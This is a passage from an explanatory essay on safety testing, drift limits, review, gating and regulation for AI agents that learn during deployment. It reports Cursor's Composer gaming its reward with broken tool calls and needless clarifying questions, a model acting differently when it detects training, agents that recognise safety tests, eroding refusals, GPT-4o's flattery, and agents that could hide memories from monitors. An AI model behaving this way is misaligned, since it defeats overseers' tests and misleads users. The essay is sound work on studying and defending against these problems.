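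The argument depends on agents questioning their goals as well as their methods. The post notes that several researchers doubt this will happen, but gives three reasons to expect it: agents must choose between conflicting instructions, some developers encourage models to reflect on their values, and agents will meet situations where nobody has worked out what people would want. These points are reasonable, but they show only that agents are likely to reflect on their goals, not that this reflection would override their training.

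Goals might also spread from one agent to another through shared notes or weight updates. The post describes chatbot personas that have persuaded users to publish text online that recreates the persona elsewhere. Agents that share a memory could pass on such text without a person's help. The post also cites an argument that values involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an agent with such values has a reason to pass them on.

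The loss of control over generalisation has the most support so far, because Shao's refund agent learned the wrong lesson from its ratings. But it learned a bad rule of thumb, which would be a stretch to call a new goal. According to the post, all three risks are much worse when updates can take an agent arbitrarily far from the tested version and when nobody can read those updates. The post also mentions benefits: written memories give overseers something extra to inspect, and a developer might correct a mistake soon after it first appears.

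### Why a test result expires

A safety test result describes the agent as it was when tested. If the agent is frozen, the result holds until the next release, provided the test covered the conditions that matter, but once the agent learns, the result describes a past version.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, testers confirm that the assistant refuses to write malware. Its weights then change as users accept, reject and correct its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. They may test companies' security for a living, for example. So the assistant learns to usually give way when a user objects, and over thousands of conversations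 its refusals weaken without anyone attacking it.

The feedback in this example can't correct the mistake. Suppose 1,000 users object to a refusal, 950 for good reasons and 50 because they want to do harm. If the assistant gives in, all 1,000 are satisfied. The people harmed by the answers to those 50 don't rate the conversations, so user satisfaction favours giving in every time.

Barez describes two other ways the result could go out of date. The assistant could learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers' legitimate questions, so the original test would understate its capabilities. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of a safety test and behave more carefully there than elsewhere. Users can deliberately steer an agent's learning towards behaviour its developer wants to prevent.

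Barez limits the problem to changing weights, which are harder to repair than notes. But the agents that Zhao and Shao studied lost safety behaviour through notes alone, so a test result can also stop being valid while the weights stay the same.

If the company tested the agent constantly, the agent might learn to pass the tests without getting safer. The company can prevent this by testing a copy of the agent with learning switched off, as Das and colleagues did.

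Scale remains a problem for testing. If 10,000 customers each have a separate memory, the company has 10,000 agents to test. Asking each agent 100 questions five times after every nightly update would take 5 million answers a night. Most of those questions would concern one shop's rules, and a general-purpose assistant would need far more questions.

### Simulated histories and forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose to test where an agent's learning could lead. The developer would put many copies of the agent through long simulated histories before release. Some histories would follow a script, including scripts designed to cause trouble. In others, simulated users would react to what the agent did, or the agent would choose its own next task. At regular intervals the developer would pause learning, test the agent's capabilities and propensities, and resume learning.

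For the support agent, one history might contain six months of polite customers, another a holiday season full of complaints, and a third a supervisor who praises every refund. If approvals stay at 99% in the first two and fall to 70% in the third, the company knows to watch for that kind of praise.

The histories would also supply training data for a monitor. Each pause gives an example made up of the agent's state at that moment, the conversations that followed, and its measured behaviour some time later. From enough examples, a model could learn to forecast behaviour $h$ steps ahead:

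$$\hat{b}_{t+h} = m(z_t, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+h})$$

where $z_t$ is the agent's present state and the $x$ terms are the inputs it is expected to receive. The forecast should include honest uncertainty. If the monitor gives a 20% chance that approvals will fall below 95%, that should happen in about one in five such cases. The monitor could also flag an agent whose future has become hard to predict. For learning within a single session, researchers have already used a statistical model to predict a language model's behaviour as evidence builds up in its context. Pacchiardi and colleagues have not built the full system, so nobody knows how well it would work for agents that learn over months.

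One obstacle is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially, which is why weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks even though the equations are well understood. If the initial difference is $\delta_0$, it grows roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that describes the system. The forecast is useful until the difference reaches the largest error $\Delta$ that the company can accept:

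$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Suppose differences in the support agent's behaviour double every five sessions. If the company can measure that behaviour to within 0.1 points and needs forecasts accurate to within 10 points, its forecasts will last about 33 sessions. Measuring ten times more precisely would add only about 17 sessions.

The other obstacle is that an agent may have several stable end states, called attractors. Similar histories can all lead to the same one, so a company that tests only those histories would miss the others. Shao's refund agent suggests how this might happen. Once it had linked refunds with high ratings, each further refund could earn another high rating and confirm the link. A company that simulated only histories without that first unreasonable refund could conclude that the agent was safe.

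Testing a sample of histories can reveal a bad end state but cannot rule one out. If 300 randomly chosen histories all end well, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such histories end badly. With 10,000 separate agents, that still allows up to 100 bad ones. The estimate also holds only if the simulated histories resemble real ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that developers might be able to build artificial memories as large as real ones, but would find it much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months of use.

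Pacchiardi and colleagues anticipate the objection that any general-purpose agent that learns will have both problems. They reply that this is an empirical question, which their proposed experiments would help answer. That is a reason to run the experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work. They also suggest designing agents that are easier to forecast. An update rule can make similar states more alike, a limit can keep the agent from accumulating experience beyond the reliable forecasting period, and an automatic cut-off can pause or reverse learning when forecasts start to fail. Developers would have to adopt these designs voluntarily, and some would have commercial reasons not to.

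Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that existing output filters aren't enough. They would keep the filters, but expect them to miss new tendencies or catch them too late. Shao's refund agent supports this, because each refund message could be polite enough to pass a filter. They say that fine-tuning and adversarial testing, which developers already use to explore possible behaviour, don't use information about what a particular deployed agent has experienced. They also reject full testing after every learning step, the usual approach in older research on narrow systems, because general-purpose agents have too many tasks and too many separate copies. This last argument is weaker for a company with one shared agent and a few dozen important rules, because it could test every rule each night.

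### Drift limits

Barez suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that passed its tests, with an automatic retest if it moves too far. The choice of starting point is critical. Suppose the support agent asks for approval on 99% of large refunds at its review, and the company updates it every evening. An update passes if the score falls by no more than 0.5 points from the evening before. In the worst case, each update uses the whole allowance:

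| Updates | Asks for approval | Loss since previous version | Loss since reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 97.0% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 96.5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 89.0% | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 79.0% | 0.5 | 20.0 |

After 40 updates, the agent pays 21 of every 100 large refunds without asking, and it has passed every check. A rule that capped the total loss at 2 points from the reviewed version would have stopped it at the fifth update. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example with compounding losses. If each generation of an agent loses 1% of its remaining safety compliance, the total loss after 50 generations is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%.

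Both examples are arithmetic and assume that every change goes in the same direction. If each update moved a score up or down by 0.5 points at random, the typical change after 40 updates would be only about 3 points. But there are reasons to expect more losses than gains. An agent that starts at 99% has almost no room to improve. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* also argues that safety reduces performance, so a process that selects for performance will tend to remove safety unless it is part of the score. Zhao's results fit this, since compliance with harmful requests rose for every model.

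A company would struggle to apply the 0.5-point check anyway. With 100 test cases, half a point is half a case. Telling 99% from 98.5% with any confidence would take about 4,000 cases for each version. The larger total limit is easier to test, but small tests can still raise false alarms. If the agent never changed and the company ran 100 cases every evening, there would be about an even chance of at least one false alarm in 40 evenings. With 1,000 cases, false alarms would be very rare.

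If the company knew the most damage a single update could do, it could also work out how long a full test stays valid. If no update could lower the score by more than 0.5 points and the company could accept a total drop of 2, the result would stay valid for four updates, which is four days with nightly updates or four weeks with weekly ones. Nobody can currently guarantee such a limit. Shao's refund agent, for example, was stable for 50 rounds and then changed within ten.

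### Which distance to measure

The approval score is a useful measure of how much the agent differs from the reviewed version, because the company knows what the score means. But it covers only one behaviour, and a company can't write a test for every behaviour that might change. A more general measure compares the agent's answers to a fixed set of questions, on any subject, with the reviewed version's answers.

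For the three small models that trained on bank statements, science questions and arithmetic, Paula and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's predictions and its original ones. Across 18 saved versions, a larger divergence went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.68. The correlation was −0.85 in the original training order but only −0.29 when they reversed it, and the weaker figure could easily be chance.

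Models with similar divergences could also perform very differently. After the final lesson, Qwen had a divergence of 3.27 and Llama 3.80, but Qwen's arithmetic score was 0.8 points above its level at release, while Llama's was 26.3 points below. Paula and colleagues conclude that divergence is useful for monitoring but not yet for setting thresholds for intervention. They measured accuracy in small models, so their results do not show whether divergence predicts a loss of safety behaviour.

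The direction of the comparison matters too. Suppose the reviewed agent asks for approval 99% of the time and pays without asking 1% of the time, and the present agent's figures are 79% and 21%. The divergence used by Paula and colleagues weights each difference by how often the present agent behaves that way:

$$0.79\ln\frac{0.79}{0.99} + 0.21\ln\frac{0.21}{0.01} \approx 0.46$$

Weighting each behaviour by how often the reviewed agent showed it gives 0.19. The version that gives 0.46 is more sensitive to an agent that starts doing something it almost never did before, which is usually what a safety check is meant to detect.

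Comparing each version only with the previous one is even more misleading with this measure than with scores. In the example, the 40 nightly divergences add up to less than 0.01, but the total distance from the reviewed version is 0.46.

As with retention, an average can hide a serious change. If 10 of 1,000 questions concern large refunds and the divergence on those is 0.46, the average rises by less than 0.005. The general average is therefore useful mainly for finding changes that nobody thought to test for. Even then, it only shows that the agent's answers have changed. Someone has to read them, because divergence also rises when an agent correctly learns a new returns policy.

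### Checks on internal structure

Barez also asks whether a company could examine the model itself. Interpretability researchers try to identify which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. If they knew which parts made the coding assistant refuse to write malware, they could check after each update that those parts still worked. Barez compares this with checking that a car's brakes are still connected, instead of taking the car for another test drive.

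Such a check might require little enough computation to run on every update, because it would examine a few parts of the model rather than a huge range of possible requests. It might also give earlier warning, if those parts deteriorated before the model's behaviour visibly changed. Neither benefit has been demonstrated yet. Current methods describe a model at one moment, and Barez says there are no mature methods for tracking its structures as it learns. Researchers would also have to show that the parts identified at release are still the ones that matter after thousands of updates, since a model could keep its old refusal mechanism and learn a way around it.

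Checking only the weights of an agent that learns through notes would find nothing, so the company would have to examine the model while it reads its notes. Zhao and colleagues did something like this with Qwen3 32B by estimating how much each part of the prompt influenced its output. The influence of the notes stayed strong through the model's layers, while that of padding of the same length faded. This shows that the model was using the notes, but notes that made it safer would produce the same result.

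The agent's written reasoning may be easier to check. Das and colleagues found that learning agents reasoned about safety differently from their non-learning copies, and they report that a monitor reading this reasoning could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. Such a monitor would work only while agents reason in readable text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that if an agent could store and retrieve memories without writing anything down, much of its reasoning could be hidden from the monitor.

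## Whether an agent should change without review, and how fast

A company that knows its test results will expire has to decide what must happen before the next change takes effect. In a review, someone with the power to refuse a change looks at the evidence and decides whether to permit it. Suppose the support agent has just learned from its supervisor's correction about opened paint. The company could handle the change in four ways:

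| Arrangement | What happens to the change | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | It waits until a person has examined it | The reviewer, before it reaches any customer |
| Automatic tests | It takes effect if the agent passes a fixed set of tests | Nobody looks at this change; whoever set the tests decided earlier what would pass |
| Review afterwards, by sample | It takes effect at once, and a person later examines some of the changes | The reviewer, but only by rolling it back |
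| No review | It takes effect at once | Nobody |

Sampling is fairly good at finding a fault in a shared agent, because later versions usually contain it too. If the supervisor examines every fifth update, she will soon reach a version with the fault. Sampling works less well when customers have separate memories. If 20 of 10,000 memories contain a bad lesson and she reads 100 at random, she has about an 82% chance of missing them all.

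### Cursor's five-hour updates

Tab, one of the AI models in Cursor's code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one. Users supplied the training signal by accepting or rejecting suggestions.

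In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. It has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version and records how users respond.
2. It converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the weights, and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through several sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
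5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The loop takes about five hours. The speed helps training as well as users, because the method works best on reactions to the version Cursor is currently training, and a slow release would leave it learning from reactions to an old one. The post doesn't say whether a person reads the test results each time, so Cursor could be releasing each version after a quick review or automatically when it passes the tests.

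In a comparison between groups of users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error. These are reasonable measures of whether programmers liked the result, but they wouldn't show, for example, that the code had become less secure.

Composer also found two ways to game its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of edits, and Composer learned to put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are sometimes appropriate, but the reward did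 nothing to limit them, and the rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because real users notice when a model isn't helping them. The argument has some merit, since training on artificial tasks also leads to reward hacking and has no users to complain about it. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor later warned that heavy use of such tasks had made a newer Composer more prone to reward hacking. But the argument only applies to faults that users dislike.

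### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that users initially liked. It also flattered them, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The model didn't learn while in use, but OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that these ratings, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

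OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, with paying users due to follow later on Tuesday.

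The update had passed the checks that could have stopped it. It did well on standard tests of ability and behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

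OpenAI then said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and user comparisons looked good. It began adding tests for flattery, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

### The argument for prior review

The case for having someone review every change in advance rests on four premises:

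1. A test vouches only for the version that someone tested.
2. Learning can alter an agent's safety behaviour.
3. Harm can happen before anyone detects the fault.
4. Reviewers catch faults that automatic tests miss.

Last night's test results are often still good evidence about tonight's nearly identical agent, but a small change can have a large effect. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system that retrains small language models, reports a case in which 17 extra training examples, chosen to fix two remaining errors, lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, more than doubling the error rate. Old results therefore lose some value with each change, though they don't become worthless, and a company can reasonably retest less after a change whose effects it can trace.

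Even the tested version may behave differently in use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who worked on Composer, says that the model can sometimes tell an artificial environment from a real one and behaves differently in training. A reviewer who relies on the same artificial tests will miss this difference, which is a reason to look at real use as well.

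The experiments in which agents complied with more harmful requests after harmless lessons support the second premise, but they were simulations. The more serious objection is that learning can also improve safety, in which case review delays the repair. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night, waiting a week for a full review would have prolonged the harm. A company can allow for this by letting emergency changes go ahead before review if they return the agent to a reviewed version or remove permissions, and reviewing them afterwards. Other repairs are less clearly safe, since notes that taught agents to refuse harmful requests also made them refuse harmless ones.

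One objection to the third premise is that many faults do very little harm. A programmer who gets a bad suggestion from Tab ignores it, and reviewing every update to prevent that would probably do more harm than good. The premise matters where mistakes are seriously harmful or permanent. For example, restoring the old GPT-4o didn't undo anything people had done on the flattering version's advice.

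Some harms are also too rare to show up in a small trial. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it answers billions of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some questions produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. Prior review with too few tests would also miss these harms, so their rarity is at least as much a reason for better testing as for review.

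The fourth premise is the most disputed. Automatic tests are consistent and inexpensive to run, and *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports a case study in which such tests caught severe regressions early without slowing releases. Human reviewers get tired and approve changes without enough scrutiny. The GPT-4o case supports both sides, because testers sensed a problem that the scores didn't show, but their doubts didn't stop the release.

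*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses simple probability to show that a reviewer adds protection only if her mistakes differ from those of the tests. Suppose the tests and the reviewer each wrongly pass 30% of harmful updates. If their errors are independent, only 9% of harmful updates get past both. If she reads only the test scores, she will tend to approve whatever the tests passed, and close to 30% will still get through, so she needs to use the agent herself or read its conversations.

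That takes time, so hurried review easily becomes a formality. An update every five hours means about 34 a week. One full-time reviewer who did nothing else would have 71 minutes for each. If a proper review takes a day, she can do five a week. I think the objection about formality is a reason to limit how often the agent changes, since a company that can't review 34 updates a week properly can still review five. The company can check whether the review is real by occasionally submitting an update with a known fault and seeing whether she rejects it. She also needs the power to refuse updates, though who should hold that power is a separate question.

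### Agents that don't change also decay

One objection to the whole argument is that refusing or delaying a change isn't automatically safe, because an unchanged model can get worse. The best-known evidence predates today's language models. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of prediction model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on a year of data and tested it on later data, repeating this from many starting dates. In 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, predictions got worse as the model aged.

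The researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes, so a sudden break in the data doesn't explain the decline. Some models still failed abruptly. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while a simpler model trained on the same data stayed accurate. The 91% figure measures how often performance declined, not by how much.

*AI Gone Astray* (2022) reconstructed commercial methods for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tested them on hospital records. One model's score fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. The score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

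These figures don't transfer directly to a support agent, which mostly goes wrong when a particular fact changes, such as the returns period. But they do show that a company can't review an agent once and then leave it alone. They don't justify skipping review, because decay is a reason to make good changes, and retraining can also make bad ones. Vela and colleagues warn that automatic retraining risks catastrophic forgetting, and say that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid it.

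A decision about review should weigh the harm it prevents against the harm caused by waiting. A week's review does almost no harm if an agent is getting slightly worse each month, but if the shop changed its returns period this morning, the agent will give wrong answers for a week. The four premises therefore make a strong case for prior review where a fault could do serious or permanent harm before anyone noticed, but a weak case for delaying every note about opened paint.

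### How many updates ship before anyone notices

The calculations below are illustrations, and only some of their inputs come from real cases. If a company updates its agent every $U$ hours and takes $D$ hours to notice a fault, the number of further updates it ships in the meantime is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{D}{U} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. OpenAI took roughly three days, or 72 hours, from the start of the GPT-4o release to be sure of the problem. At Cursor's interval of five hours, 72/5 = 14.4, so 14 more updates would ship first.

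The company would then have 15 updates to check. If every version from the faulty update onward shows the fault, the company can find that update in at most four tests by testing the middle version, ruling out about half the updates, and repeating. Repairing the agent is harder because the later updates were based on users' reactions to a faulty agent, so removing the original update alone might not remove its effects. Rolling back all 15 would be safer, but it would also discard three days of useful learning. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that continual updates make it hard to tell whether the original training or later learning caused an incident, and suggests requiring developers to log what a model learns in use.

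### How many tests it takes to see a fault

Noticing a fault can take much longer than three days when the harm is rare. Suppose the agent gives a harmful answer to 0.10% of requests, and an update raises that to 0.15%. To compare the two versions, the company needs about this many test cases for each:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.0010 and $p_2$ is 0.0015. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size), $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. The test then needs about 78,000 cases per version. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such calculations for language models and uses the same power and false-alarm rate in its example.

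In each row below, the harm becomes half as common again:

| Rise in harmful answers | Test cases per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.10% to 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.010% to 0.015% | 780,000 |

A program could perhaps generate and mark 78,000 short answers in five hours. A person who spent a minute on each would need 1,300 hours. Running only 1,000 cases would be much faster, but the test could reliably detect a rise in harmful answers only if they became roughly ten times as common. At 34 updates a week, this smaller test would also give a false alarm nearly once a week.

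Perfect results can also be very weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a test with no harmful answers favours one possible rate of harm over another twice as high. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, 458 harmless answers favour the lower rate by ten to one. If they are 0.05% and 0.1%, 520 harmless answers favour it by only 1.3 to one. Once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless answers favour the lower rate by less than two to one.

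More skilful testing can reduce the number of tests needed. In an invented example from Kaur, a campaign of attacks succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary test. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both models can't help the company tell which kind it has, however high the success rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes another shortcut, which is to steer a model so that rare answers come up more often and then estimate how common they would normally be.

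### A rule for the update interval

Let $B$ be the time it takes to roll the agent back. A cautious company would choose an update interval of at least

$$U \ge D + B$$

If the company leaves enough time between updates to notice a fault and undo it, only one update could have caused the fault, and rolling back loses only what the agent learned in that update. The agent also never learns from reactions to a fault that nobody has found yet. If a fault takes three days to notice and one to roll back, the company could update every four days, or every three if it can reliably stop new updates as soon as it sees a problem.

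$D$ varies with the fault. Cursor's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so a five-hour interval may satisfy the rule for faults that annoy them immediately, but not for insecure code that nobody examines for months. The company should base $D$ on whichever seriously damaging fault takes longest to detect, though it may not know which fault that is.

The rule also doesn't limit the damage from one bad update. If people use the agent $v$ times a day and the fault raises the rate of harm by $\Delta$, the expected number of extra harmful answers is

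$$v\,\Delta\,(D+B)$$

with $D$ and $B$ in days. At 1,000 conversations a day, a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% that lasts four days produces two. At 10 million a day it produces 20,000. If that would be intolerable, the company has to find the fault before release, and this is the strongest case for prior review. Three invented agents show how the rule works in practice.

A **fraud filter** should not have a single update interval, because its two kinds of mistake take different amounts of time to discover. Suppose customers complain within six hours when it wrongly blocks their payments, but cardholders take 30 days to dispute fraud it misses. With an hour for rollback, the company could update every seven hours if it checked only for wrongly blocked payments, but only about once a month if it waited for disputes. Monthly updates are far too slow when fraudsters change their methods every week.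 An update that only blocks more payments could go live the same day, with a cap on how many customers it affects. One that approves payments the old version would have blocked should wait the full 30 days for disputes.

A **private writing assistant** serves one person, who reads each suggestion before using it and can delete any note it keeps about her style. She notices a bad suggestion in minutes, and it affects nobody else, so the assistant can reasonably change after every session without prior review. But she may not catch a fault she enjoys. An assistant that gradually learned to praise every draft could please her for years, so its developer should test for flattery separately.

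A dosing assistant helps nurses check 200 prescriptions a day. If an update raised its rate of dangerous errors from 0.10% to 0.15%, collecting evidence from 78,000 prescriptions would take 390 days, and by then the assistant would have made about 39 extra errors. The hospital can't wait that long, so someone should review each change in advance, or at least approve a plan that states which changes are allowed and which tests they must pass. But delay is also dangerous when the assistant doesn't know about a newly discovered drug interaction. One pharmacist could write a warning and another could review it within the hour, before it is added, because the change is small and both of them can read it.

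### Gates, staged rollout and automatic pauses

In gated learning, each proposed change has to pass a check before it joins the agent. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* gives a condition for when learning through a gate pays off. Let $\pi$ be the share of proposals that help, $G$ their average gain, and $L$ the average loss from the rest. If the gate accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of the helpful proposals and $\beta$ of the harmful ones, the agent improves on average when

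$$\pi\alpha G > (1-\pi)\beta L$$

Suppose 60% of proposed changes raise an agent's score by two points and the rest lower it by five. Without a gate, the average proposal lowers the score by 0.8 points. With a gate that accepts 90% of the helpful proposals and 30% of the harmful ones, the average proposal raises it by about half a point. If each harmful change lowered the score by ten points instead, learning would make the agent worse even with the gate.

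A gate that looks only at the average score can miss a good deal. Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, built one that compares the old and new versions case by case, counting what each update fixes and what it breaks. In one run, an update fixed 42 cases and broke 28 that had worked. The average had improved, but the gate rejected it. Zhang also ran the system with and without the gate on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites:

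| | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| Final score on new tasks | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| Working cases broken | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Bad releases | 0 | 4 |

The ungated agent had a slightly higher average score, so anyone looking only at the average would have preferred it. A "bad release" here is one that breaks more than a set number of working cases. The gate checks for nearly the same thing, so the gated agent's count of zero bad releases is less impressive than it seems, and the difference in broken cases is more informative.

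*SAGE* (2026) adds a statistical test that accepts an update only if its wins over the old version are reliable. With this test, updates broke fewer working cases than with an average-score gate in 19 of the 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models, and tied in the other. The test also led to the highest final score in all 20, which suggests that a careful gate needn't make the agent less capable.

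A gate covers only what its tests measure, and a test becomes less useful with repeated use. *ReForge* (2026), which uses a language model to revise video-streaming software, acknowledges that its acceptance test uses the same 16 recorded episodes that prompted each revision. The model also receives the scores of its earlier attempts, so it can adjust later ones to suit the test. A company can reduce the problem by keeping some test cases hidden and choosing the passing mark in advance. It should also ensure the agent can't change its own gate.

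Gates and prior review can work together. In *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, a new configuration must pass fixed safety checks, improve on a target chosen beforehand, and receive explicit authorisation. The design doesn't cover changes to weights in use. A shop that rents its model from a developer also needs a gate because the developer may change the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that such customers write down the behaviour they depend on and test each new version against it.

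Staged rollout limits how many people a bad update reaches. In a shadow test, the new version processes real requests but its answers have no effect. In a canary release, it serves a small share of users first. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends both, with automatic rollback if certain measures get worse. It also suggests stricter release rules for agents with powerful tools than for agents that can only read data.

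Small stages can miss rare harms. If one request in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer and the canary serves 10,000 requests a day, there is about a 90% chance that its first day passes without one. The full release, at a million requests a day, would produce about ten a day. Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. By measuring which test questions came closest to producing the bad behaviour, they could forecast its appearance at up to 1,000 times as many requests. Staging also fails when users like the fault, as they did in OpenAI's small trial. And a company that updates every five hours can't watch each version for a day before starting the next.

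An automatic pause stops learning when a measure crosses a limit. For example, a limit on Composer's rate of editing could have stopped the retraining once the model began asking questions to avoid work. A pause works only if the measure reveals the fault, and the measure can go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor tuned to the released version may raise alarms about things the agent has since learned to do properly.

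Pausing learning also leaves the faulty version in use, so the company has to decide whether to roll back, switch the agent off, or restrict its tools while someone investigates. For the support agent, suspending refunds would be sensible, because it could still answer questions about orders. Someone then has to decide when learning may resume. If staff restart learning after every alarm without finding the cause, the pause only delays the bad update by a few hours.

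## Pre-approved change in medical devices and EU law

A company that can't properly review every update may be able to get a range of updates approved in advance. Under a pre-approved change plan, a regulator accepts a list of future changes and the tests each must pass. A listed change that passes its tests can take effect without a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a detailed scheme of this kind for medical devices that contain AI, and the EU's AI Act has a briefer rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn.

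*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) notes that drugs and traditional devices are often difficult to change once they are on sale, while software is fast and easy to update. Machine learning algorithms can improve as data accumulate, but medicine would lose much of that benefit if every update needed its own approval.

### How the FDA's plans work

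In the US, a company that changes an authorised device normally has to apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan that FDA authorised along with the device.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The current edition is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which National Law Review dates to 18 August. The guidance isn't binding, although the statute is. Both editions ask for three parts:

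- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same ones. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the company will manage its data, retrain the algorithm, test it against pass marks set in advance, and release the update. The last step includes telling users and, where it applies, monitoring the device in real use.
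- The **impact assessment** sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will limit the risks.

A company can't use a plan to change what the device is for. If it wants to sell a skin-cancer detector as a test for eczema, it has to apply again, however well the new version performs. It will probably also have to apply again if a planned change misses its pass mark or the company departs from the protocol. If the company releases such a change without the required approval, the device becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the agency can seize it or seek an injunction.

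Under the plan, FDA doesn't review each update, but the company still must, because FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve design changes and keep records of them. FDA doesn't intend to re-examine those updates when the company next applies for something else, so it relies on the company to run the agreed tests properly and reject updates that fail.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

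A locked algorithm gives the same answer to the same scan until the company releases a new version. An adaptive one changes itself in response to the data it receives in use. The FDA treats these as the ends of a range, from mainly locked devices, which the company updates once a year or less, to fully adaptive devices, which adjust to new data continuously.

The agency will consider plans for both but is more cautious about adaptive devices. It calls automatic updating an evolving area, suggests that companies set boundaries for these updates, and advises them to discuss their plans with the agency before applying. Adaptive devices are also hard to reconcile with the rule that the manufacturer must approve design changes, unless approving the boundaries counts as approving every change within them.

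According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan, 15 of them in radiology. A company can use a plan just to release an occasional new version of a locked algorithm, so the figure doesn't mean that 28 devices were learning from patients. It is harder to establish whether any authorised device learns continuously in use, but the one described below doesn't.

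### A device that reads lung scans

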